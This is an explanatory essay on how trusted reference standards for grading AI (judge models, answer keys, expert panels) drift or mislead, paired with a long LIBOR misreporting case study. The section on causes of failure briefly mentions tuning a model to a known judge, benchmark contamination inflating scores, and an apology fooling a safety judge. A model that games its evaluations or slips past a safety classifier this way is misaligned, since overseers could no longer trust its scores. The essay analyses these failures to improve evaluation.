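# When trusted reference standards for judging AI stop tracking the truth

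## What a reference standard is and how it goes wrong unnoticed

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a reference standard, or reference, is whatever evaluators treat as correct when they grade a system. They compare the system's outputs with the reference and publish a score, such as 57% correct or 4.2 out of 5. A reference can contain mistakes from the start, lose accuracy over time, or stay equally accurate but become too coarse for the systems it now grades. These problems can go unnoticed because the scores can keep appearing in the same format, with the same number of decimal places.

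AI evaluation relies on three main kinds of reference. A judge model is an AI model that grades the outputs of other AI models. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a stronger model than the one behind a company's product rates the product's conversations, a dashboard plots the average rating, and engineers get an alert when the average falls. An answer key is the set of correct answers or tests stored with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions for comparing systems. Researchers often call the key's entries gold labels. Each physics question in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam has one final answer, and a model earns the point if its own answer is equivalent. An expert panel is a group of qualified people whose verdicts the evaluation takes as correct, such as the dentists whose X-ray readings are used to test software that looks for infected teeth.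 Medicine uses panels because most conditions have no single error-free test, as *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out.

### The reference and its target

The target is the fact or quality that the reference should indicate. For the dental software, the target is disease in the jaw, and the reference is a dentist's opinion of a picture of the jaw. The two are easy to confuse. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* that a study of diagnostic accuracy assumes its reference detects the patient's true state. But the study calculates how well the new test agrees with the reference.

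An AI system's score can depend heavily on the reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was an expert's reading of the same image the software received. In one study, a commercial product family found 92.3% of the cases that two readers had marked on the same X-rays. When other researchers compared it with specialists' blind readings of three-dimensional scans, it found 47.9%. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design (the first used only 20 X-rays), so the choice of reference can't account for the whole gap. But when a flat X-ray doesn't show a lesion, the dentist and the software both miss it, and an evaluation that uses the dentist's reading as its reference records the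 tooth as healthy and the software's answer as correct.

### Random error, bias and drift

Random error is variation in the verdict unrelated to the output being judged, as when a judge model gives an essay 3 out of 5 on one run and 4 on the next. Bias is error in the same direction every time, such as a preference for long answers whatever their content. Measurement theorists connect random error with poor reliability and bias with poor validity. A judge that gives the same verdict on every run may still be wrong. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that research on judge models has concentrated on reliability and neglected validity.

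Averaging over many items removes most random error from ratings on a scale, but not from pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a grader reverses one verdict in ten at random, and the system gets 80 answers out of 100 right. The grader passes 72 of the 80 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so the system scores 74%. A larger test would make that score more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

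Drift is a change over time in how closely the reference follows its target. Engineers use the word more narrowly. The international vocabulary of metrology, in JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift*, limits it to changes in the measuring instrument and excludes changes in the thing it measures. The wider sense is more useful for AI because a reference can become less accurate without changing if its target changes.

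The usual evidence that a reference is sound is agreement, the rate at which two graders give the same verdict. This evidence is weaker than it looks because graders can make the same mistakes. If two graders each misjudge 100 outputs out of 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both are right on about 810 outputs and both wrong on about 10, so they agree on about 820. If they instead misjudge the same 100 outputs, they agree on all 1,000, even though they are no more accurate and the second grader's verdicts add no information to the first's.

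Correlated errors are mistakes that several graders make on the same items, and AI models make a lot of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two responses in pairs that already had a trusted label. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. A panel of ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller models in two ways, provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) documents that shared errors leave no contradictions when they are internally consistent, so an evaluator can't count on contradictions to reveal them.

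### Four causes of failure

The most obvious cause is that the reference changes. A judge model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can install a new version without telling anyone. The engineers in Li's example then see ratings fall and cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. Replacing a judge on purpose carries the same risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. It still wrote a separate, specific justification for each proposal, but Zhang and Yang conclude that the pipeline was no longer measuring anything, even though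 it still returned scores.

A second cause is a change in what the reference has to grade. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term judge drift for a fixed judge that loses its agreement with human graders because the conversations it grades have changed. Another such change is the arrival of stronger systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models grade one another on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge chosen as the best model of its year will therefore grade its successors too harshly, even though the judge has not changed.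 Strong systems are also a problem for answer keys. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks no longer reliably separated the top models.

A reference can also go out of date when the world changes. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, stores China as the answer to which country has the most people, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular factual benchmarks and found that 24% to 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of those questions. These figures are approximate because the current facts came from an automated web search, which human reviewers found correct in about 90% of a sample. LIBOR, a benchmark interest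 rate for loans between banks, had the same problem when banks stopped making most of the loans it described.

Finally, people and models adapt to the reference. Some of this is deliberate, as when banks misreported the borrowing costs behind LIBOR. Developers can tune a model to the tastes of a known judge, or test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt was enough for a safety judge to classify it as harmless. Adaptation can also be unintentional. If a benchmark is on the web, its questions or answers can end up in training data collected from the web, and a model may then be tested on material it was trained on. This is called contamination.

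### An answer key that is wrong on 5% of items

A score reflects both the system's performance and the reference's mistakes. Some of those mistakes count against the system as failures and others count in its favor as successes, and the total does not distinguish between them.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 50 of the stored answers (5%) are wrong. The example assumes that these errors are spread evenly over the questions a system can and cannot answer, and that the system never matches a wrong stored answer by luck. A system that answers 600 questions correctly has 30 of those answers marked wrong, so it scores 57% instead of 60%. Its 430 recorded failures consist of 400 real mistakes and 30 correct answers marked wrong. Because errors in the stored answers cause only 7% of the recorded failures, an evaluator who reads a few dozen of them to learn what the system finds hard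 will mostly see real mistakes.

Some years later, a much better system takes the same test and answers 980 of the 1,000 questions correctly, or 98%. Errors in the key cause 49 of these answers to be marked wrong, so the system scores 931, or 93.1%. Those 49 answers make up 71% of its 69 recorded failures, and the other 20 are real mistakes.

The key hasn't changed. It lowered the first system's score by 3 points, when that system's real error was 40 points, and the second's by 4.9, when its real error was only 2. Suppose a third system cuts the second's real mistakes by half, from 20 to 10. Its recorded failures drop from 69 to about 60, so a 50% improvement shows up as 14%. A perfect system would score 95%, and its developers might spend a lot of money looking for the missing 5%. The key can still distinguish a 60% system from a 98% one, but it no longer accurately measures the error that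 remains.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that a leading model had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed eight of these failures to the model.

The assumption about luck simplifies the arithmetic, but it leaves out errors in the answer key that help the system. On a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer will sometimes match a wrong entry in the key and earn a point. These points can nearly cancel the ones the system loses when its answer is right and the key is wrong. In an image-recognition test that *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes, correcting the labels turned 26% of the best model's recorded errors into successes and 13% of its recorded successes into errors. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded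 that the old labels were fine.

Contamination can raise a system's score while making it less accurate. Suppose the 98% system has memorised the 50 wrong entries and repeats them, while it answers the other 950 questions as before. It gets 931 of those 950 right and also receives credit for its 50 wrong answers. Its score therefore rises from 93.1% to 98.1%, while its true accuracy falls from 98% to 93.1%.

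### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a pass-or-fail grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The values for the faulty key and the uncontaminated 98% system are as follows.

| True quality of the output | Key passes | Key rejects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (980) | 931 | 49 | Sensitivity 931/980 = 95% |
| Bad (20) | 0 | 20 | Specificity 20/20 = 100% |

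The 60% system gives the same two percentages (570 of 600, and 400 of 400). So a grader's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while the share of its rejections that are correct falls from 93% to 29%, because that share also depends on how many of the outputs are bad.

An evaluation needs both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, because a judge can easily do well on either one alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and gives every system a score of 100%. The paper's more realistic example is a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which overrates every system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates every system above it. A system that is right half the time scores 60% and one that is right 95% of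 the time scores 87%, so a real gap of 45 points shrinks to 27. An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true accuracy, but can't get those two numbers from the score itself.

### Evidence from outside the score

The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere else. An anchor set is a fixed set of items with settled answers that the grader regrades at intervals. Li argues that because the items never change, only a change in the judge can change the results. An anchor set is therefore good for detecting a silently updated judge, but it can't detect the other three causes, since a grader using the faulty key, for example, would grade the anchors the same way every time.

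A fresh sample is a set of recent outputs that the evaluator draws at random and has people label independently of the reference. If the sample held 200 answers from the 98% system, careful labellers would accept about 196, but only about 186 would match the key. The ten or so disputed answers would show the evaluator which entries in the key are wrong. This works only if the labellers are more accurate than the reference and don't tend to make the same errors.

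A screen is a statistical test that flags suspicious patterns for investigation without proving their cause. On the benchmark with 50 wrong entries, a screen should flag any score above 95%, because a system can score that high only by matching some of the wrong answers. The system may have memorised them or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

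## How misreporting in LIBOR was detected

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate published every business day as a measure of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set other rates. For example, a company might pay LIBOR plus 2% on its loan. Traders used it in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By 2012, contracts worth well over $300 trillion depended on LIBOR. LIBOR was the reference, and the banks' real borrowing cost was its target. The banks that supplied the figures resembled an expert panel, except that they were reporting on themselves and had a financial stake in the result.

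### The daily question and the trimmed average

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a judgment on the convictions of two traders, describes how LIBOR was set. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, chose a panel of banks for each currency, with 16 banks for the US dollar. Every morning each bank stated the rate at which it could borrow in a "reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. if it asked other banks for offers and accepted one. A bank did not need to have borrowed anything that day, and *LIBOR* (Hou and Skeie, 2014) notes that it was not required to back up its answer. Each bank answered for 15 loan lengths, from overnight to a year, including some, such as seven months, for which there was little or no lending. The BBA then published each bank's answers under that bank's name.

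The BBA's agent calculated the official rate by ranking the banks' answers, discarding the top and bottom quarters and averaging the rest. Suppose eight banks, the smallest panel allowed, submit 2.70, 2.72, 2.74, 2.75, 2.77, 2.78, 2.82 and 2.90%. The agent discards the two lowest and two highest rates and averages the middle four, which gives a LIBOR of 2.76%.

Trimming limits how far one bank can move LIBOR, but even a trimmed submission can affect the rate. If the bank at 2.78% submits 2.70% instead, its figure drops out, but 2.72% moves into the middle four and LIBOR falls by 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 2.745%. Trimming also does not correct a bias that all the banks share. If all eight report 20 basis points less than they would really pay, their ranking stays the same and LIBOR comes out 20 basis points too low.

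Banks had two motives for misreporting. The first was to look sound. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a bank that admitted to paying more than its competitors to borrow risked starting a rumour that it was in trouble, so some banks understated their borrowing costs, which people in the market called lowballing. A bank could lowball and still submit one of the highest rates on the panel. The bank that submitted 2.90% in the example may have been paying 3.10%. Barclays said in its defence that its quotes were often in the top quarter and so did not count towards LIBOR. Hou and Skeie answer that the relevant comparison is with the bank's own cost.

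The second motive was trading profit. In November 2005, a manager of derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York emailed the colleague in London who submitted the bank's dollar rates. His traders were due to receive one month's interest on about $15 billion, and he wanted a higher one-month rate that day. The colleague had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The other seven quotes in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so LIBOR was 4.29063% instead of 4.29%. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth about $7,800.

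Lowballing keeps quotes too low for months, which opens a gap between LIBOR and other measures of borrowing costs. Misreporting to suit a trader's contracts may raise quotes one day and lower them the next, so the distortions tend to cancel out in a long average. The UK Supreme Court notes that nobody could have spotted this second kind just by looking at the submitted rate.

### Comparison with other borrowing costs

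The first public doubts about LIBOR came in September 2007, when analysts at the research arm of ICAP, a broker that arranges loans between banks, reported in a newsletter that the rate looked low. They attributed this to a shortage of lending and the banks' habit of changing their quotes slowly.

In April and May 2008, the Wall Street Journal published a more systematic comparison, checking each bank's dollar quotes against the price of credit default swaps, which insure against that bank's default. The price of a swap rises when investors think the bank has become riskier, and other banks should then charge it more for loans. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, reports that from January 2008 onward the quotes were too low to be consistent with the swap prices.

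There were innocent explanations for the mismatch between LIBOR and the price of default insurance. A bank that lends for three months wants compensation for the risk of default and for parting with cash it may need, but default insurance covers only the risk of default. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued in 2008 that such comparisons could not separate the two. The most heavily traded default insurance also runs for five years, while the longest LIBOR loan ran for one. Insurance for shorter periods is traded less often, so its price is a noisier measure of default risk.

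King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, dealt with the maturity problem by using each bank's insurance prices at every available maturity to estimate its default risk over the exact period of the loan. In their data, which ran from August 2007 to June 2013, credit risk explained on average only about a fifth of the gap between LIBOR and a nearly riskless rate. For much of the period after the crisis, the quotes hardly responded to insurance prices. This counts against the newspaper's yardstick, because honest quotes might not have followed it either. But King and Lewis also estimated that misreporting had lowered LIBOR by as much as 35 basis points at the height of the crisis, and they strongly rejected a version of their model without misreporting. The size of the estimate depends on their assumptions about how banks choose what to report.

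Another check compared LIBOR with other short-term interest rates. Taylor and Williams (2008), in *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market*, found that LIBOR and comparable rates were highly correlated but that persistent deviations had appeared. The high correlation does little to show that LIBOR was accurate, because a rate that is 25 basis points too low every day still correlates perfectly with the correct one.

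Evidence about the rates banks actually paid is more direct. *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility* (Cheun and Raskin, 2008), an internal note at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected reports from brokers and from the bank employees who borrow on their banks' behalf. Several of them said that many LIBOR banks were bidding for funds at up to 25 basis points more than they had quoted for the same maturity on the same day, and some said that such gaps had existed since at least August 2007. If accurate, these reports are hard to explain innocently, because they compare a bank's bids with its own quotes. But they were anecdotal, and the 25 basis points describes only the largest gaps.

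Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery later made the comparison with data, using two independent measures for 2007 to 2009, according to Romero (2018) in *Leaving LIBOR*. One was the set of bids in the Term Auction Facility, an emergency program in which the Federal Reserve auctioned loans to banks. The other came from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire does not label payments as loans, so researchers have to infer which ones are. Kuo, Skeie and colleagues (2013) developed a method for inferring loans longer than overnight in *Identifying Term Interbank Loans from Fedwire Payments Data*. It matches a payment from one bank to another with a slightly larger payment coming back later. If $100 million goes out and $100.25 million returns 30 days later, the extra $250,000 implies an annual interest rate of 3%.

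LIBOR generally moved with both measures but was consistently 20 to 30 basis points below them. The higher auction bids are striking because those loans required collateral, which normally makes borrowing cheaper, while LIBOR was a rate for unsecured loans.

Even so, the gap could have had causes other than lying. The Federal Reserve accepted collateral that was hard to use elsewhere during the crisis, so a bank might reasonably have bid more for the Fed's loans. Some banks in the two datasets were not on the LIBOR panel, and weaker banks pay more to borrow. The matching method can mistake other payments for loans, and King and Lewis cite research suggesting that its errors can be large. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery considered several explanations and reasonably concluded only that the gap was consistent with banks trying to avoid the appearance of distress. The two measures had different weaknesses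 but gave gaps of similar size, which is stronger evidence than either alone, though neither could show that a particular bank's submission was a lie.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. For dollar loans, LIBOR was for long periods lower than EURIBOR, a similar European benchmark for which each bank estimated what a typical bank would pay rather than what it would pay itself. Hou and Skeie suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. If most banks believe they are more creditworthy than the typical bank, they will honestly give lower figures for themselves than for others.

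### Quotes that were too similar

A second approach is to screen the panel's own answers for improbable patterns. This needs no outside yardstick.

Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors examined the quotes for one-month dollar loans. For each day, they calculated the coefficient of variation of the middle eight quotes (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is zero when all eight are identical. It was almost always close to zero from early August 2006 to early August 2007, and it changed abruptly at both ends of that period.

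| Date in August 2006 | Most common quote | Banks submitting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.405% | 7 |
| 4 | 5.420% | 12 |
| 7 | 5.370% | 8 |
| 8 | 5.370% | 14 |
| 9 | 5.330% | 12 |

The last row is the most suspicious. Twelve banks moved on the same morning to a figure that none had submitted since June, although they were not supposed to see each other's quotes before the BBA published them. Abrantes-Metz considers three explanations. The banks might have had identical costs, but they differed in size, assets and debts, and she finds it hard to see why their costs would match for twelve months and then stop matching. They might have learned to follow one another without any agreement, but then the quotes should have converged gradually. She considers the third explanation, an explicit agreement, the most likely, though she adds that a screen cannot prove it.

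Her argument underrates what the banks had in common. The Federal Reserve ended two years of interest-rate increases on 8 August 2006, a few hours after that day's LIBOR was set, and then held its rate at 5.25% until September 2007. So the banks all had the same fresh news on the morning of 9 August, and the main influence on short-term dollar rates hardly changed for the next year. Investors also saw little difference in risk between big banks at the time. King and Lewis started their dataset in August 2007 partly because there was "virtually no interesting variation" in default-insurance prices or LIBOR spreads before then. Many submitters also relied on brokers, who sometimes suggested a specific rate, so banks that followed the same broker's suggestion would submit the same rate without any agreement between them.

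This doesn't show that the quotes were honest, but twelve matching quotes may contain much less information than twelve independent ones, just as ten AI judges with correlated errors can be worth only three or four independent judges. Regulators suggested to Abrantes-Metz that the banks had all been copying one index. She replied by asking how they could all have started on the same day without an agreement. But uniform quotes had appeared before August 2006. In the Deutsche Bank case, nine months earlier, seven of the middle eight quotes for the same kind of loan were identical, and the eighth was the manipulated one. A screen that treats uniformity as suspicious would have found those quotes less suspicious because the false one differed from the rest.

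Connan Snider and Thomas Youle tested for a more specific sign of manipulation, quotes bunched near the cut-off for inclusion in the average. They reasoned that a bank trying to lower LIBOR gains nothing by reducing its quote further once that quote is excluded. In the example with eight banks, the bank at 2.78% can lower LIBOR by the maximum 1.5 basis points by submitting 2.72%, and submitting 2.70% has no further effect. They found severe bunching in three-month dollar quotes throughout 2009, though banks might also have bunched their quotes just to avoid standing out.

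Abrantes-Metz and two colleagues tested dollar LIBOR against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally occurring figures. Auditors use the law to look for invented numbers. Dollar LIBOR violated it from early 2006 to the summer of 2007, but this is hard to interpret because a rate that stays near 5.3% for a year keeps repeating the same digits whether or not anyone manipulates it.

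Her most persuasive example concerns another financial benchmark, which she does not name. Several times a year, certain derivatives paid out according to its value on three consecutive days. One group of banks submitted identical quotes on exactly those days and different ones just before and after, while the other banks' quotes varied as usual. This screen uses a motive to predict which banks will behave oddly and when, and the other banks serve as a control group. General market calm would have affected both groups and would not have lasted exactly three days.

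### The rise after a newspaper article

The third kind of evidence was the banks' reaction to being watched. Cheun and Raskin noted that three-month dollar LIBOR rose by 17 basis points over the two days around the Wall Street Journal's first article, published on 16 April 2008. This was its largest two-day increase since 9 August 2007, the day usually taken as the start of the crisis. The one-year rate rose by 21 basis points in the week of their note in May, when LIBOR was in the news again. They checked whether investors had changed their expectations of Federal Reserve policy, but prices in related markets suggested that this could not account for much of the May rise.

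A newspaper article about LIBOR gives a bank a reason to submit a more accurate figure, but gives lenders no obvious reason to charge banks more. After the first article, the BBA also announced that it would strictly enforce its rules and review the panel earlier than planned.

But there were only a few such episodes, the market was already volatile, and other news could have come out on the same days. Honest banks might also have changed their answers. Cheun and Raskin found widespread confusion about the definition of LIBOR, even among panel banks, and a submitter who reread the question after seeing it in the newspaper could have concluded that his earlier answers, though honest, were too low. The size of the rise also does not measure the size of the error, since banks may have corrected only part of it.

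Cheun and Raskin wrote that, beyond the anecdotes and the sudden rises, it was "difficult to find convincing evidence of actual misreporting." There was little public data on what banks actually paid to borrow. Lenders had also begun to charge different banks very different rates, so one bank's cost was a poor guide to another's.

Some of the measures used to check LIBOR were faulty too. Analysts had pointed to a gap between LIBOR and a Federal Reserve series of dollar deposit rates. Some of them realised only later that the series consisted of indicative quotes from a broker, ICAP. It provided them at about 9:30 a.m. in New York, and they were meant to reflect the upper end of what the best banks paid. Part of the apparent error in LIBOR therefore came from the Federal Reserve series.

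### What the investigations added

The investigations began in 2008 and became public in March 2011. They gave the authorities access to the banks' internal emails and chat messages, which provided direct evidence of misreporting that the statistics had only suggested. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, found an instruction from Barclays management to "keep LIBOR submissions lower to protect Barclays' reputation." Barclays admitted submitting false answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *LIBOR* (2012). Romero reports that banks had paid more than $9 billion in fines by 2018.

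The messages also showed that the other motive for misreporting, to benefit a bank's trading positions, was common. Cheun and Raskin had mentioned this motive but did not think it was the main cause of the false quotes that people were complaining about in 2008, and they may have been right about those quotes. But the investigators learned that banks had been adjusting their submissions to suit their traders since at least 2003, well before the crisis. Traders and submitters at different banks and brokers did one another favours, with promises of steaks, Champagne and even Ferraris. One trader reminded a colleague of "the importance of a low fixing for us today."

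The public comparisons had found a gap of 20 to 30 basis points that lasted for months. The Deutsche Bank submission differed from the expected one by half a basis point, on one day, in a direction that depended on contracts that were not public. No comparison with outside borrowing costs was precise enough to detect that. Checking whether the bank's quotes moved with its positions would have required its trading records, which outsiders did not have.

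### What a screen can prove

Economists disagree about how much the screens contributed to detection. Abrantes-Metz argues that they triggered the investigations and that the misconduct might never have been discovered without them. Banks that were profiting had no reason to confess, and UBS applied for leniency only in 2011, soon after the investigations became public. The timing gives her argument some support, since the newspaper's analyses appeared in April and May 2008, her first paper followed in August, and the investigations began in October.

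However, insiders had raised concerns before the screens made the suspicion public and quantified it. Romero describes a 2007 email in which a Barclays employee told several people, including New York Fed officials, that LIBOR submissions looked unrealistically low. The brokers and the banks' own borrowing desks had also complained before her paper appeared.

Hou and Skeie are more sceptical about what the patterns mean. They point out that manipulation can occur without producing the patterns the screens look for, and that those patterns can have other causes. Even after the settlements, they considered the statistical evidence limited and thought the internal messages had been key to showing intent.

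Abrantes-Metz does not claim that a screen can prove wrongdoing. She compares it to an ultrasound scan that finds a lump in the thyroid. The scan can't show whether the lump is cancer, but it is useful because it gives the doctor a reason to order a biopsy. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof from a screen, but it doesn't show how often screens are wrong. Her best figures come from Brazil, where the competition authority used screens to choose 10 cases from hundreds of complaints about local petrol cartels and found direct evidence of collusion in 6 of them.

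A success rate of 60% is useful to an agency with limited staff. But the screen's sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from it, because nobody knows how many of the complaints the screen passed over involved cartels and how many involved innocent markets. In Italy, researchers tested a screen on two cartels, in motor fuel and baby milk, that the authorities had already exposed. The screen would have caught both, which is some evidence of sensitivity, but the test did not measure false alarms.

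Screens also helped expose later scandals, and Abrantes-Metz lists foreign exchange among the markets where they gave the first warning. In 2013 Bloomberg journalists reported that exchange rates often jumped just before 4 p.m. in London, when a widely used daily benchmark was set, and then quickly reversed. Regulators later obtained traders' chat-room messages, and in 2015 four large banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the dollar-euro exchange rate.

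The outcome for gold was less clear. She and Albert Metz reported in 2014 that large price moves during the afternoon gold fixing, a conference call in which a few dealers agreed on a price, were falls much more often than rises. A few months later the UK's financial regulator fined Barclays £26 million over the gold fixing, but that case concerned one trader's orders on one day in June 2012. It confirmed that someone had manipulated the fixing, but not the pattern over several years that she and Metz had found with their screen.

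### The Hayes and Palombo ruling

The messages showed what traders had asked for, but the courts had to decide whether the resulting submissions were false. Between 2013 and 2019 the UK's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Seven were convicted at trial, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, received 14 years in prison in 2015, which an appeal court reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, who traded at Barclays, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR.

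Hayes admitted asking submitters for high or low rates to help his trading. He argued that the LIBOR question often had no single right answer. If loans were available at a range of rates, any rate in that range was a true answer, and he had wanted submitters to choose the one that suited him. The trial judge told the jury that this could not be a defence because, as a matter of law, a submission that took any account of trading advantage was not a genuine assessment of the bank's borrowing cost, even if the bank would have submitted the same figure anyway.

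In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was wrong and quashed both men's convictions. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, reasoned that a submission was a statement of opinion about what a loan would cost, and that such a statement is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion. Whether a submitter believed his figure was therefore a question of fact for the jury. Jurors could treat a trader's request as evidence that the submitter did not believe the figure, but the judge could not require them to.

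The court also held that more than one rate could be correct. The lower appeal court had argued that a bank with offers between 2.50% and 2.53% would take the cheapest, so 2.50% was the only proper answer. Leggatt agreed for a bank that had real offers, but submitters usually had none. They were estimating what a loan would have cost if they had asked for one, and a submitter could honestly believe that the rate was between 2.50% and 2.53% without knowing exactly what it was. Leggatt called it "irrational optimism" to always submit the lowest figure in that range.

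Leggatt found nothing wrong with an earlier ruling that the BBA's definition did not allow a bank to consider its trading advantage when choosing from the range. But he reasoned that a submission could break that rule and still be the submitter's genuine opinion, and the charge against Hayes depended on false submissions. The court found the convictions unsafe because it could not say that a properly instructed jury would have been bound to convict Hayes, but it did not find either man innocent. It said that there was "ample evidence" on which such a jury could have convicted, much of it from Hayes's own interviews with investigators.

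An American appeal court had gone further in 2022, when it reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, including the manager who had emailed London about the one-month rate. It held that prosecutors had to prove that the bank could not have borrowed at the rate it submitted. Leggatt pointed out that on this test no inflated submission could be false, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate. He thought the test would be practically impossible to meet even for a submission that was too low, if nobody had been trading at the time. Hayes's lawyers did not rely on the American decision in the Supreme Court and accepted that in English law an opinion can be a lie.

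Misreporting in LIBOR was hard to detect because banks submitted estimates of what a loan would cost them. If they had reported the interest on their last loan, an auditor could have compared the report with the loan contract. An estimate can be wrong because it is far from the real cost or because it isn't what the submitter believes. Market data can help detect the first kind of error, but only when the error is larger than the range of defensible answers. If that range is three basis points wide, a submitter can move his answer by two, for money, and still submit a defensible figure. To detect the second kind, investigators have to establish what the submitter was thinking, which is why the messages mattered so much.

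The people who designed these benchmarks knew they were collecting opinions and expected averaging to cancel out the bias. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of the EURIBOR code, said in a witness statement that a bank with two equally appropriate rates could pick the one that suited its commercial interests, and that the subjective views of 64 banks would lead to "a balanced, objective reference rate." Averaging works this way if the banks' interests are as likely to favor a higher rate as a lower one. During the crisis, their interests mostly favored a lower rate because every bank wanted to look safe.

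Parliament has since made it a specific crime, under the Financial Services Act 2012, to mislead people who are setting a benchmark. But the prosecution must still show that the statement was false or misleading and that the person who made it knew this or was reckless about it.

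## How LIBOR lost its underlying market and was retired

After the scandals, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began to regulate LIBOR, and in 2014 ICE Benchmark Administration (ICE) took over from the BBA as administrator. The rules for submissions became much stricter, but LIBOR failed a second time, even without dishonesty, because banks had largely stopped making the loans it described.

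In *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017), the FCA's chief executive described one combination of currency and loan length for which about a dozen banks submitted a rate every business day. In all of 2016, those banks carried out only fifteen transactions of a size that might have counted. Over about 250 business days they would have made about 3,000 submissions, so at most about one in 200 could have been based on a loan made that day.

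Bailey called this an extreme example. More transactions supported the popular rates, but still not many. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated that the whole dollar panel made six or seven usable transactions a day for one-month and three-month LIBOR, two or three for six-month LIBOR, and about one for one-year LIBOR, with none on many days. So even for the most heavily used rates, most panel banks had no new loan to report on a typical day.

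Banks had found other ways to fund themselves. Duffie and Stein (2014), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial-Market Benchmarks*, attribute part of the decline to central banks' policies after the crisis, which left banks with so much cash that they had less need to borrow from one another. New regulations also pushed banks towards more stable funding. Short-term unsecured borrowing from large lenders supplied on average 8% of the liabilities of the largest US banks between 2004 and 2008, and less than 3% by late 2019, according to Bowman, Scotti and Vojtech (2020), in *How Correlated is LIBOR with Bank Funding Costs?*

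Bailey stressed that he did not suspect further wrongdoing and that the panels still contained the right banks. If there was no active market, he asked, "how can even the best run benchmark measure it?"

### How expert judgement filled the gap

ICE (2018) set out a three-level procedure for submissions. A bank with enough transactions of its own submitted their average rate, giving more weight to larger loans and to those made closer to 11 a.m. A bank without enough transactions used a figure derived from other transaction data. A bank with neither used expert judgement, following an internal procedure agreed with ICE.

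Suppose a bank last took out a six-month loan three weeks ago, at 1.50%, and market interest rates have since risen by 0.10 percentage points. Its submitter might reasonably submit 1.60%. That answer is honest and may well be right, but there is no current loan to compare it with. Submitters at other banks are watching the same market prices, so their answers may agree closely even if none of those banks has borrowed recently.

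Judgement also made LIBOR look smoother than the market. Duffie and Stein describe a trial in which an industry group calculated a version of dollar LIBOR from real transactions, using data on 40% to 45% of all unsecured bank borrowing. This version stayed reasonably close to LIBOR for one-month and three-month loans, which suggests that the banks' judgement was not far wrong in those years. But the new rate varied more from day to day at every loan length tested, so someone who saw only the published figures could have mistaken LIBOR's smoothness for precision.

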